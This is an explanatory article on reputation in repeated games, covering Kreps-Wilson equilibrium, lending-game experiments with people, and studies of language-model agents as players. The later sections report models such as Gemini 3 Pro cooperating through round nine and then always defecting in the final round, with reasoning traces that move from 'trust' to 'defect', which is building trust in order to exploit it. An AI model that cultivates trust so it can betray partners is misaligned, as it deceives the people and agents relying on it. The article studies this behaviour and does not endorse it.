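# How AI agents form, rely on and exploit reputations in repeated strategic interaction

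## Repeated games, hidden types and language-model players

An agent's reputation is what others believe about it, and about what it will probably do next, based on its past behavior. Economists and political scientists use the idea to explain why a firm fights a price war that loses money, or why a government sticks to a threat it would rather drop. Game theorists gave the idea a mathematical form in the early 1980s. More recently, researchers have put language-model agents into the same games. A large language model receives the rules, a history of play and a choice to make, and a program carries out its answer as a move.

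In *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, Camerer and Weigelt (1988) had people play an eight-round lending game. In each round, a lender decided whether to make a loan, and a borrower who got one either repaid it or kept the money. Most borrowers did better in any single round by keeping the money, but a few had payoffs that made repaying the better choice. Lenders did not know which kind they faced.

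In a repeated lending game, a borrower who repays the first loan gives the lender some reason to think better of them, so a reputation starts to form whether or not the borrower wants one. The lender relies on that reputation by making a second loan because the first was repaid. The borrower exploits it by repaying early loans to keep new ones coming, then not repaying the last. Before the last loan, this borrower's record can match an honest borrower's exactly. Telling them apart takes either a final round, when repaying no longer brings another loan, or some evidence about why the borrower repaid earlier.

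### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

Most of the experiments use one of two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a set of standard tests of cooperation among language models, used these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
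| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other player does, 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If both defect, they get 1 each, though they could have had 2 each by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition for this dilemma as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation payoff for defecting alone, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone.

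Lending is different because one side moves first. David Hume described the problem in the eighteenth century with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each needs the other's help, but neither expects the favour to be returned, so both lose their harvests. In a simple form of the modern version, the trust game, the first player either keeps 10 units or passes them to the second player. The experimenter triples the 10 units to 30, and the second player returns either 20 or nothing.

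| What happens | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player keeps the 10 | 10 | 0 |
| First player passes, second returns 20 | 20 | 10 |
| First player passes, second returns nothing | 0 | 30 |

A second player who cares only about the payoff keeps all 30. A first player who expects this keeps the 10, and both end up worse off than they might have been.

People often trust strangers they will never meet again. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* summarises a 1995 experiment by Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe, in which first movers could send any part of $10 to a partner. Thirty of the 32 first movers sent something, $5.16 on average. Of the 28 second movers who had been sent more than $1, 12 gave back $1 or nothing, and another 12 gave back more than their partner had sent. Each pair played only once and every decision was anonymous, so no one could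 have been building a reputation. Some cooperation in a repeated game would therefore happen even without reputation, and a test of reputation needs a comparison case in which the players have no record or no future together.

### Why a known last round undoes cooperation

Suppose two players face the prisoner's dilemma ten times and both know the number of rounds. In round ten, neither has any future cooperation to protect, so each defects. Both can work this out in round nine. Since cooperating in round nine can't prevent defection in round ten, each defects there too. The same reasoning applies to round eight and so on back to the first round. Solving a game of known length by starting from its last round is called backward induction.

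People do not follow this logic, though it is hard to fault. When Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in 1950, the colleagues did not defect throughout. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash, commenting on a draft, thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to reason back through a hundred moves. In later experiments, people's cooperation declines as the end approaches but is usually still between 10 and 20 per cent in the final round, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026).

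Players cannot use backward induction if they don't know which round is the last. In the game used by Tewolde and colleagues, each round was followed by another with a probability of 0.8. Against a partner who plays grim trigger, which means cooperating until the first defection and never again afterwards, steady cooperation earns 2 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 10 points on average. Defecting from the first round onwards earns 3 + 0.8 × 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 7, so a purely selfish player has good reason to cooperate.

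The German economist Reinhard Selten found a case in which backward induction looks wrong as well as demanding. Trockel (1986) retells it in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*. A chain has shops in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop, knowing what happened in the earlier towns. The chain earns 5 in a town if the rival stays out, 2 if it tolerates the rival and 0 if it starts a price war. The rival earns 1 if it stays out, 2 if the chain tolerates it and 0 in a price war.

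In the twentieth and last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it would tolerate a rival, and the rival enters. The chain then has no reason to fight in the nineteenth town or, by the same reasoning, in any earlier one. It collects 2 in every town, 40 in all. But suppose it fights the first seven rivals and earns nothing in those towns. If the next nine rivals stay out, it earns 5 in each of their towns, for a total of 45 with four towns still to come. The eighth rival must decide whether to rely on the proof that the chain will not fight or on the seven price wars it has watched. Selten found deterrence plausible, and he called this conflict the chain-store paradox.

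### Hidden types and Bayes' rule

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, resolved the paradox by making the rivals unsure whether the chain is "strong" or "weak". There is a small chance that it is strong, meaning that it prefers fighting to giving way even in a single town. Otherwise it is weak, and every price war costs it money. Strong and weak are types, which are hidden facts about a player that others must infer from its moves. A type can describe a player's payoffs, as here, or a fixed strategy. Li and Pei (2021), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, contrast a commitment type, which repeats one action whatever happens, with a strategic type, which can imitate it for as long as that benefits it. They apply the idea to firms that promise quality, governments that promise low taxes and central banks that promise low inflation.

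The probability an observer gives to a type before seeing a move is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them. For a borrower who has just repaid:

P(honest | repaid) = P(repaid | honest) × P(honest) ÷ P(repaid)

Suppose a lender believes that 10 of 100 borrowers are honest and always repay, and that the other 90 are opportunists, half of whom will repay this round. The lender then expects 10 honest borrowers and 45 opportunists to repay, so the chance that a borrower who repaid is honest rises from 10 per cent to 10 ÷ 55, or about 18 per cent. A borrower who defaults is certainly an opportunist. If every opportunist repays this round instead, all 100 borrowers repay and the chance stays at 10 per cent. How much a good deed should improve a reputation therefore depends on how many bad types would have done it too.

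In Kreps and Wilson's worked example, a fight only slightly raises rivals' belief that the chain is strong. The prior probability is 1/10. If a rival enters when four rivals remain, a weak chain fights with probability 7/9, so a fight raises the belief only to 1/8. If the chain gives way once, the belief falls to zero and stays there. Even so, the small prior is enough to deter the rival, because the chain would give way with probability 1/5 and entry pays only if that probability exceeds 1/2. Earlier in the game the chain would fight whatever its type, because a price war costs 1 now and revealing weakness costs more later. Entry therefore becomes attractive only near the end. In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) reached a similar conclusion, that a costly fight against early entrants can be rational whatever the profits in any one market, because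 the resulting reputation keeps others away.

Kreps and Wilson used a sequential equilibrium, in which every move is best given the players' beliefs and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. If a player does something that no type was supposed to do, Bayes' rule gives no answer, and the theorist has to pick a belief. Kreps and Wilson admit that their choice is somewhat arbitrary and that others would also work. An experimenter who marks a model's belief as wrong after such a move is therefore judging it against an assumption. The theory also allows lapses by players with a reputation to protect. Li and Pei prove that even an extremely patient player may, in some equilibria, depart from the commitment type's action a substantial share of the time.

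### Third parties, promises and costly acts

So far the lender has judged the borrower by their dealings with each other, which is direct reciprocity. Indirect reciprocity means helping or refusing someone because of how that person treated third parties. It needs a channel for that information, such as a public record or gossip, and a way to interpret it. A borrower who once refused to help a known cheat may deserve credit for it, but an observer who sees only the refusal cannot know that.

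Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models in four games, comparing repeated play with one partner to play with a new partner each round. They rescaled payoffs so that 0 stands for everyone defecting and 1 for everyone cooperating. The models averaged 0.07 in games played once and 0.59 with the same partner every round. With a new partner every round, they averaged 0.32 when they saw a record of that partner's recent moves, and 0.23 when the record also covered whom the partner had been dealing with, although in theory the fuller record can support full cooperation. The models punished defection, defecting 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. But they were poor at rewarding cooperation, and cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history.

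If an honest borrower and an opportunist are equally likely to promise repayment, Bayes' rule implies that the promise should not change the lender's beliefs about which type they face. Game theorists call this kind of announcement cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by making it. Cheap talk can still help when the parties want the same thing, such as agreeing on a place to meet. An act that requires a sacrifice can tell the lender more, if one type finds the sacrifice easier to bear than the other. The distinction matters in international politics, where governments try to judge each other's resolve, the willingness to accept losses and risks rather than give way. Experimenters can also measure the signal-action gap, which is the difference between what an agent announces and what it then does.

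### How a language model becomes a player

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) describe the basic procedure in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*. Each prompt contained the payoff table written as a few sentences of rules, the history so far and a question, which the model answered with one letter. A program then worked out the scores and added the round to the history for the next prompt. Each game lasted ten rounds. They labelled the two options F and J so that words like "cooperate" would not steer the answer.

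The models remember only what the experimenter puts in the prompt. Tewolde and colleagues supplied the last three rounds, so a model that seems to forgive an older betrayal may not have had it in its prompt. They also told every model to maximise its own points, and models given another goal might have behaved differently. Leaving a small detail out of the prompt can change which game is being tested. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models kept cooperating about nine times in ten through to the end of a 15-round prisoner's dilemma. The first version of the paper scored this against backward induction, but the models had not been told that round 15 was the last, and a corrected version dropped the comparison. The models in *CoopEval* did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect that this may reflect how often the game appears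 in training data.

A model's beliefs about its partner are harder to determine than its moves, but one approach is to infer them from those moves. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) fits each model's play to simple rules: always cooperate, always defect, grim trigger, or tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. Against exploitative partners with a bad reputation, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 mostly fitted "always defect", while GPT 5.2 often fitted tit-for-tat. However, the same moves can come from different beliefs. A player who always defects may expect the worst of its partner or may not care what the partner does. Different rules can also produce the same moves, as tit-for-tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation do against a partner who never defects.

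Experimenters can also ask a model for a prediction, a probability or a trust score. The answers are easy to compare with Bayes' rule, but it is less clear that they determine how the model plays. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), groups of GPT-5.2 and groups of Claude Opus 4.6 earned the same average payoff, 2.00, in a game about sharing a restaurant bill, although the average trust scores they gave were 1.17 and 2.58 respectively. Asking can also alter the behaviour under study. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4, by now an old model, coordinated better with its partner if it first had to predict the partner's move. Having the relevant information did not always lead GPT-4 to cooperate. When the prompt stated that the partner would defect once and then always cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round, which earned the highest possible score.

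Many models write out their reasoning before they move, and these traces can reveal motives that the moves alone cannot. Researchers often have a second model read them. Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to check each trace for 15 kinds of justification listed in advance, so a motive missing from the list would have gone uncounted. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports that in ten-round games, the traces of Gemini 3 models often mention "trust" and "reputation" up to round nine, then switch to "strategic" and "defect" in round ten. One would expect this from an agent that had been building a reputation in order to use it, but it isn't proof. A trace may not reflect what drives the choice, and a model can produce a fitting explanation for a move it would have made anyway.

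Researchers can also look inside the network at its activations, the numbers it computes while processing the prompt. They can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether the partner is, say, honest or opportunistic. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's move changes too, which requires access to the model's internals that outsiders seldom have for the leading commercial systems.

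## The lending game: what sequential equilibrium predicts and what people did

To tell whether an agent is building a reputation in order to exploit it, an experimenter needs to know what such an agent would do in each round. This can be worked out exactly for Camerer and Weigelt's lending game, which is close to the chain-store game. Repaying a loan corresponds to fighting a rival, and refusing a loan corresponds to entering the market, so the solution that Kreps and Wilson found for the chain-store game also applies here.

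In one version of the experiment, everyone knew that a borrower had a one-in-three chance of being honest. Schmidt's thesis, *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models* (1994), re-analyses the experimental data. It gives the payoffs of lenders and opportunists in francs, a laboratory currency that subjects later exchanged for dollars.

| What happens | Lender | Opportunistic borrower |
|---|---|---|
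| No loan | 10 | 10 |
| Loan, borrower repays | 40 | 60 |
| Loan, borrower defaults | −100 | 150 |

Each borrower met eight lenders, one per round, and every lender saw what had happened in the earlier rounds. Each lender decided only once per game and so had to consider only whether that loan would pay.

### Solving the game from its last round

A lender who thinks the borrower will repay with probability r expects 40r − 100(1 − r) from making the loan and 10 from refusing it. The two are equal when r is q = 110 ÷ 140, or about 0.786. This threshold is high because the lender loses far more from a default than it gains from a repayment.

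In the last round, an opportunist defaults because there is no later loan to protect. Only an honest borrower repays, so the lender should lend only if the borrower is honest with probability at least q.

In the second-to-last round, if the lender's belief that the borrower is honest, p, is below q, neither always repaying nor always defaulting is a stable plan for opportunists who receive a loan. If opportunists always repaid, the last lender would learn nothing from a repayment, still hold the belief p and refuse to lend. The opportunist would end up with 60 + 10 = 70, when defaulting at once would have brought 150 + 10 = 160. If opportunists always defaulted, a repayment would prove honesty and the last lender would lend. An opportunist could then repay, get the last loan and keep it, collecting 60 + 150 = 210 instead of 160.

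In equilibrium, opportunists repay some of the time, just often enough that a repayment raises the last lender's belief to exactly q. At that belief, the last lender does equally well by lending or refusing and can lend some of the time, which leaves the opportunist with nothing to gain from changing plan.

Bayes' rule gives the rate, because the belief after a repayment is p divided by the total probability of repayment across both types of borrower. For this belief to equal q, the total must be p ÷ q. With two rounds left, the lender will lend only if that total is at least q, so p must be at least q². With three rounds left, a repayment has to raise the belief to q², so the total probability of repayment is p ÷ q², and the lender will lend only if p is at least q³.

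The same step works for any number of rounds. With k rounds left, counting the current one, the lender needs a belief of at least qᵏ. An opportunist with a loan repays for certain if the belief is already at or above qᵏ⁻¹, the level that the next lender will need. Otherwise the opportunist repays with probability

p × (1 − qᵏ⁻¹) ÷ ((1 − p) × qᵏ⁻¹)

and a repayment then lifts the belief to exactly qᵏ⁻¹.

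In equilibrium, an undecided lender lends about 64 per cent of the time. An opportunist who repays gives up 90 francs now (150 − 60) for a chance of another loan, which is worth 140 francs more to them than a refusal (150 − 10). The loss and the expected gain are equal when the chance of the next loan is 90 ÷ 140.

Because q is less than 1, the probability of honesty a lender needs in order to lend falls with each extra round remaining. In the price-war example of Kreps and Wilson, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain enjoys fighting is enough to keep rivals out while more than ten towns remain. Lenders need a higher probability than those rivals do, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of honesty is enough only when at least 29 rounds remain.

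### All eight rounds in numbers

With a prior of one third, sequential equilibrium predicts the following play. The figures for rounds five to eight are for a borrower who has received and repaid every loan so far.

| Round | Belief a lender needs | Lender's actual belief | Chance of a loan | Chance that an opportunist repays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.145 | 0.333 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.185 | 0.333 | 100% | 100% |
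| 3 | 0.235 | 0.333 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.299 | 0.333 | 100% | 81% |
| 5 | 0.381 | 0.381 | 64% | 65% |
| 6 | 0.485 | 0.485 | 64% | 58% |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.617 | 64% | 44% |
| 8 | 0.786 | 0.786 | 64% | 0% |

In round four, the belief of 0.333 is still high enough for a loan but below the 0.381 that the fifth lender will require. If every opportunist repaid, the belief would stay at 0.333 and lending would stop. Some opportunists therefore have to start defaulting, so that a repayment raises the belief.

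In a hypothetical group of 300 borrowers, 100 are honest and 200 are opportunists, and each keeps receiving loans as long as they repay. All 300 repay in the first three rounds. In round four, about 38 opportunists default, leaving 162 with a clean record. The number of opportunists with a clean record falls to 106 after round five, 62 after round six and 27 after round seven. The last lender therefore faces 127 borrowers, of whom 100 are honest, a share of about q. The 27 remaining opportunists then default.

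The opportunist earns more when lenders are unsure of the borrower's type. If everyone knew the type, backward induction would rule out lending, and the opportunist would collect 10 francs a round, or 80 in total. With the one-third prior, the opportunist can expect 370 francs, which is 60 for each of three repayments plus the equivalent of defaulting in round four and being refused loans in the last four rounds.

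If the fifth lender refuses a loan, the sixth has learned nothing new about the borrower but needs a belief of 0.485 instead of 0.381 to lend. There are therefore no more loans, however good the borrower's record.

Such games have other sequential equilibria, including odd ones in which rivals take a price war as a sign of weakness. Kreps and Wilson exclude these by requiring that a fight never lower the chain's reputation for strength. They show that the path of play is then unique, except at a few borderline priors.

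### Four predictions

An opportunist should repay in the early rounds and default more and more often towards the end. In the table, the chance of default is zero for the first three rounds, then 19, 35, 42, 56 and finally 100 per cent. A borrower who defaults at a steady rate or repays at random isn't building a reputation in the theory's sense.

In sequential equilibrium, a lender's belief that the borrower is trustworthy should not change during the first three rounds, because both types of borrower repay. From round four onwards, it should rise with every repayment. A default in any round should reduce it to zero permanently. Growing more trusting with each of the first three repayments is a natural mistake by this standard.

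Borrowers should also show more restraint when more rounds remain. The equilibrium depends on the number of rounds left, and the number already played has no effect of its own. Adding four rounds to the game adds four rounds of certain repayment at the start and leaves the last five unchanged. Cutting the game to four rounds removes lending entirely, because the prior of 0.333 is below the 0.381 that the first lender would need. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, quote Milgrom and Roberts on the general claim that they expected a reputation to be more valuable when there are more opportunities to use it.

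In equilibrium, how often an opportunist repays depends on q, which is determined entirely by the lender's payoffs, while how often an undecided lender lends depends entirely on the borrower's payoffs. If an experimenter cuts the reward for default from 150 francs to 100, opportunists therefore repay exactly as often as before, even though they have less to gain by defaulting, and lenders lend 44 per cent of the time in the late rounds instead of 64. If the experimenter instead halves the lender's loss from a default, q drops to 0.667 and opportunists repay for certain through round five, while late lending stays at 64 per cent.

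Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with the argument that, in the chain-store game, a reputation can matter even when every rival knows the chain is weak. It is enough that the rivals are unsure whether the others know. A weak chain may then fight to protect its reputation, even though no rival believes it is strong. Kreps and Wilson also consider a single rival who may also be strong, and if so would enter whatever the chain did. Both sides then have a reputation to protect. Each keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give in first, and in every round there is a small chance that a weak player does. Both can lose money for a long time, even if each was almost certain at the start that the other was weak.

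### Borrowers who repaid for longer than they should

Camerer and Weigelt found that play roughly matched the equilibrium. They ran three sessions with a one-third chance of an honest borrower and three with a one-in-ten chance, and subjects played the eight-round game many times. They concentrated on the last two thirds of the games because subjects might still have been learning in the earlier ones. According to Schmidt, the default rate rose almost without interruption from round to round in every design, as the equilibrium predicts. Lenders often lent about as frequently as the equilibrium required, though they occasionally lent to a borrower who had already defaulted.

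But opportunists repaid more often than the equilibrium predicted, and kept repaying until later in the game. Camerer and Weigelt suggested that lenders came to the laboratory already expecting some borrowers, beyond the announced share of honest ones, to behave honestly in spite of their payoffs. They called this extra probability the homemade prior and estimated it at about 17 per cent in both designs.

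In the one-third design, a homemade prior of 17 per cent raises the lenders' opening belief from 0.333 to about 0.447. Opportunists are then predicted to always repay through round four instead of round three, and to repay 86 per cent of the time in round five instead of 65 per cent. The predictions from round six on stay the same. A fairly small belief in human decency therefore accounts for the extra repayment without any change to the theory.

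Camerer and Weigelt then ran sessions with no honest borrowers, in which the lenders did not know that such borrowers had ever existed. Without a homemade prior, the equilibrium has no lending. People lent anyway, and a homemade prior of roughly 17 per cent again gave the best fit. It is impressive that all three estimates agreed, since nothing in the procedure forced them to.

Schmidt is more doubtful. Camerer and Weigelt estimated the homemade prior from only the first round with substantial default, and so used a small part of their data. When Schmidt re-estimated it from all the rounds, allowing for occasional errors by the players, it was 7 per cent in the one-third sessions, 19 per cent in the one-in-ten sessions and 20 per cent in those without honest borrowers. Estimates for individual sessions ranged from 7 to 55 per cent, so the prior probably depends on who takes part.

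Schmidt found that the reputation model still fitted much better than a simpler model in which all players randomise at fixed rates, whatever they have seen. This held for every version with a homemade prior, which allows for beliefs from outside the laboratory. Without that prior, the equilibrium described play in the sessions without honest borrowers worse than treating each decision as a coin toss.

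The homemade prior is inferred from what people did, so none of this shows that the lenders held the beliefs in the table. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) covers 28 sessions of eight-round games, with about 25,000 observations, and measures subjects' beliefs directly. Subjects predicted one another extremely accurately, but their measured beliefs were only weakly correlated with those implied by the paper's own model, in which some players learn from experience and others exploit the way they learn.

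### When the payoffs changed

A theory with an adjustable prior can fit a lot of data after the fact, so predicting what happens when the experimenter changes the game is a harder test. In *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, Neral and Ochs (1992) first repeated the lending game with the payoffs from the one-third sessions and got results much like Camerer and Weigelt's. They then lowered what an opportunist earned from a default.

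As in the worked example above, sequential equilibrium predicted that a smaller reward for default would leave borrowers' behaviour unchanged and lead lenders to lend less. Schmidt reports that neither happened, and according to Neral and Ochs, subjects responded systematically to the new payoffs, but in the opposite direction from the prediction. A homemade prior does not explain these results. By Schmidt's estimates, it had to be 11 per cent or less with the original payoffs and at least 23 per cent with the new ones, but there is no reason for a belief that people bring to the experiment to rise when the payoffs change. More likely, subjects reacted to the smaller temptation to default, and the estimated prior rose as a result.

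The design also differed from the original in that games lasted six rounds, one lender stayed with the same borrower throughout, and the experimenters repaid automatically for honest borrowers. Schmidt suspects that a lender who keeps the same partner may lend just to start a profitable relationship. These differences make it hard to compare the two teams' homemade priors. They matter less for the failed prediction, which Neral and Ochs tested by comparing two versions they ran themselves.

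This result damages the theory more than the extra repayment did. In the equilibrium, each side's randomising depends on the other side's payoffs, and this distinguishes the theory from the ordinary idea that people cheat less when cheating pays less. People's behaviour seems to have been closer to the ordinary idea.

### Four challengers or eight

Tingley and Walter tested the effect of the game's length by having subjects at a Princeton laboratory play a chain-store game with neutral labels, in which a defender faced four or eight challengers in turn. Each defender had a one-third chance of being committed, meaning that their payoffs favoured fighting. Uncommitted defenders earned 300 points if a challenger stayed out, 160 for giving way and 70 for fighting.

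Tingley and Walter calculate that an uncommitted defender facing eight challengers should always fight the first three and sometimes give way after that. A defender facing four should sometimes give way from the start. Challengers in the longer game should stay out for the first three rounds. In the shorter game, about 36 per cent should enter in each round, as long as the defender has never backed down.

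The subjects hardly distinguished between the two games. More than 80 per cent of first challengers entered in the short game, as did the great majority in the long one. Most uncommitted defenders gave way to the first challenger in both. Those who faced eight challengers had more to gain from a tough reputation, yet they fought the first one 24 percentage points less often than those in the short game. Fighting then became more common, and from the third round challengers tended to stay away from defenders who had fought. Defenders kept fighting until the second-to-last round, well after it had stopped being worthwhile.

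Defenders developed reputations that influenced challengers, who were significantly more likely to enter after seeing a defender back down. A follow-up experiment makes it unlikely that defenders fought because they enjoyed it. When the game was played only once, uncommitted defenders fought 8 per cent of the time. The prospect of more challengers clearly mattered, but having seven more to face rather than three did not have the expected effect.

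Individual behaviour also varied widely around the averages. Many uncommitted defenders either nearly always fought or nearly always gave way. One who gave way advised future players to "pick whatever option gives you 160 every time", which ignores the 300 points a defender gets when a challenger stays out. Another defender realised that fighting the first challenger would keep later ones away, but said this took a while to figure out. Practice helped somewhat, but in the fourth repetition of the eight-challenger game, uncommitted defenders still backed down about half the time in the first round. If some players ignore the future and others protect their reputations for too long, their average behaviour can look roughly like the equilibrium even if hardly anyone is playing it.

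### Cooperation when the partner's record is open

Late defection doesn't prove that a player was imitating an honest type. In *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015) tried to remove the motive for imitation and observe how people played without it. Their subjects played five ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, each against a different opponent, with one player moving first in every round. They then played five more against new opponents, who could see how the second mover had behaved in the earlier games. During the first five games, subjects knew that a second experiment would follow but not what it would involve, so they had no reason to build good records.

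In the standard theory for this game, the first mover suspects that the second mover might be a committed tit-for-tat player, and a selfish second mover exploits that suspicion. A record showing that the second mover defected near the end of earlier games should end both the suspicion and the cooperation that depends on it. Yet overall cooperation rose when records were open. First movers became more trusting when they saw good records, but not less trusting when they saw bad ones.

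Cox and colleagues suggest that players guess when their partner will stop cooperating and plan to defect shortly before then, without considering that the partner may be doing the same. With the payoffs in this experiment, a player who thinks the partner's defection is equally likely to come in any round would do best to cooperate until the second-to-last round. This explanation doesn't require players to believe that their partner might be an honest type, but the resulting long cooperation and late defection look the same as reputation building.

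Some people do build reputations deliberately. Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens counted them in an experiment that Cox and colleagues review. They let players in a repeated dilemma choose one move in case the current round was the last and another in case the game continued. Players who cooperated only if the game continued were thinking about the future. Between a third and two thirds of the second movers who cooperated did so for this reason, and the rest were returning a favour.

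### When lenders cannot be sure what they saw

Everything so far assumes that observers see exactly what a player did, but often they see only a result, such as a late payment or a faulty product, that bad luck could also have caused. *Imperfect monitoring and impermanent reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) studies long relationships in which any outcome is possible whatever the player does. As Li and Pei summarise the result, observers eventually learn the player's type, and play settles into what it would have been if they had known it from the start.

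This happens because a borrower with a very good reputation has less incentive to keep repaying. Once lenders are almost sure that a borrower is honest, they put a missed payment down to bad luck, so the borrower can occasionally miss one on purpose without losing their trust. Over a long enough record, these extra missed payments show up as a higher failure rate than an honest borrower would have. Li and Pei point out that the theorem doesn't specify how long this takes, so it is of little use for predicting what happens in a game of eight or ten rounds.

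In a short game, noise can make a reputation harder to lose. Schmidt analysed a version of the lending game in which any move may go wrong, as when a borrower's cheque gets lost in the post, so a default no longer proves bad intentions. With error rates and priors estimated from the one-third sessions, lenders start out believing there is about a 0.44 probability that the borrower will act honestly. A default in the first round lowers this to about 0.26 rather than zero, and the next lender still intends to lend 29 per cent of the time. A dependable borrower therefore gets a second chance that a borrower with a poor record would not get.

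### What a test of an AI agent has to vary

A language-model agent that cooperates for several rounds and then defects could be doing so for at least three reasons. It may be imitating an honest type, guessing when its partner will defect, or acting on what it learned from its training data, that people defect at the end. An experimenter can't distinguish these explanations with a single game of fixed length, and has to change the game to see whether the agent's behavior changes too.

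The first thing to vary is the number of rounds, announced in advance. An agent that is protecting its reputation should behave worst in a game played only once, and its restraint should depend on how many rounds remain. Reuben and Suetens's method is easy to apply to a language model, because the experimenter can ask for two moves, one to use if the round is the last and one to use if it isn't. The human results are a sensible standard for judging the agent. If it treats four rounds and eight rounds alike, it departs from the theory in the same way as Tingley and Walter's subjects did, and that alone is not evidence that it fails to understand reputation.

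Experiments need to vary the prior too, and should include a prior of zero. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about trust and betrayal, so they may well bring a homemade prior with them, and a game without honest types is the most direct way to measure it. The prompt also needs to state what each side knows about the other's knowledge, since a player may act as if it were honest merely because it is unsure what the other players have been told.

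The most demanding comparison changes only one side's payoffs at a time. Suppose the reward for default falls. If the agent playing the borrower repays more, it is reacting as ordinary intuition suggests and probably as people do. If the borrower's behaviour doesn't change and the lender becomes more cautious, that is the equilibrium response. This would be remarkable in an agent that was reasoning for itself, but less so in one that had recognised a famous game and recalled its solution, so the experimenter should also use unfamiliar payoffs and a different cover story.

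Experiments need to measure beliefs separately, after each move and before the next. The most revealing measurements come after the early repayments and after the first default. Both types of borrower would make the early repayments, so these shouldn't change a careful observer's belief about which type the borrower is. The first default should tell the observer the type with certainty, unless the prompt has said that moves can go wrong.

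## Twenty-five models in ten-round dilemmas: cooperation until the last round

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, published in April 2026, Felipe Affonso of Oklahoma State University had 25 models from seven developers play 38 standard games, in 51,906 trials. The prompt stated the total number of rounds and the current round, so a model could identify the last round, when it had least to lose by exploiting its partner's trust.

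The models played similarly in auctions and in games where players need to coordinate. They differed far more in the ten games that Affonso classed as cooperation games, which include four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent of the time.

Sixteen models, most of them cheaper, played each other, copies of themselves and simple programs such as tit-for-tat, with five trials of each pairing. The other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, cost more to run. They played only the programs, with one trial of each pairing.

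### Three ways to play round ten

The table shows how often (in per cent) some of the models cooperated in a given round, averaged over all their opponents and all the ten-round cooperation games.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 8 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 79.2 | 62.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 73.6 | 65.5 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 65.6 | 54.1 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
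| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 41.1 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 57.4 | 50.0 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Affonso distinguishes three types of model. Claude Opus 4.6 kept cooperating in most final rounds, when its partner could no longer punish a defection. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to round nine and in none in round ten. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated, so it never had any trust to exploit. The types do not match the models' developers exactly. The cooperation rate of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 dropped almost as sharply as Gemini 3 Pro's, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about half as often in the last round as in the one before.

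Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the final round, far above the 10 to 20 per cent typical of people. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a "terminal value" for this model, something it pursues for its own sake, but concedes that the model may simply not apply backward induction here. A third possibility is that Opus 4.6 kept copying its partner's last move, whatever the round. Over the whole game, it cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after a defection. If it did the same in the last round, a rate of 57 per cent implies that about 59 per cent of its partners had cooperated in round nine. That is plausible, since they cooperated 72 per cent of the time over the first nine rounds.

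Gemini 3 Pro's averages come from 61 games. It cooperated in 33 of them (54 per cent) in round nine and in none in round ten. Neither chance nor the mix of opponents can plausibly explain the drop to zero. Averaging across opponents probably makes the drop look smaller, because Gemini 3 Pro almost never cooperated with a partner who had just defected. Its round-nine rate with partners who were still cooperating must have been well above 54 per cent.

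However, an average can hide a gradual decline. If a model stopped cooperating with one program in round eight and started cooperating with another in the same round, the overall rate would not change. Ruling this out requires separate results for each opponent, which would be very noisy with only one trial per pairing.

### What a small chance of tit-for-tat does

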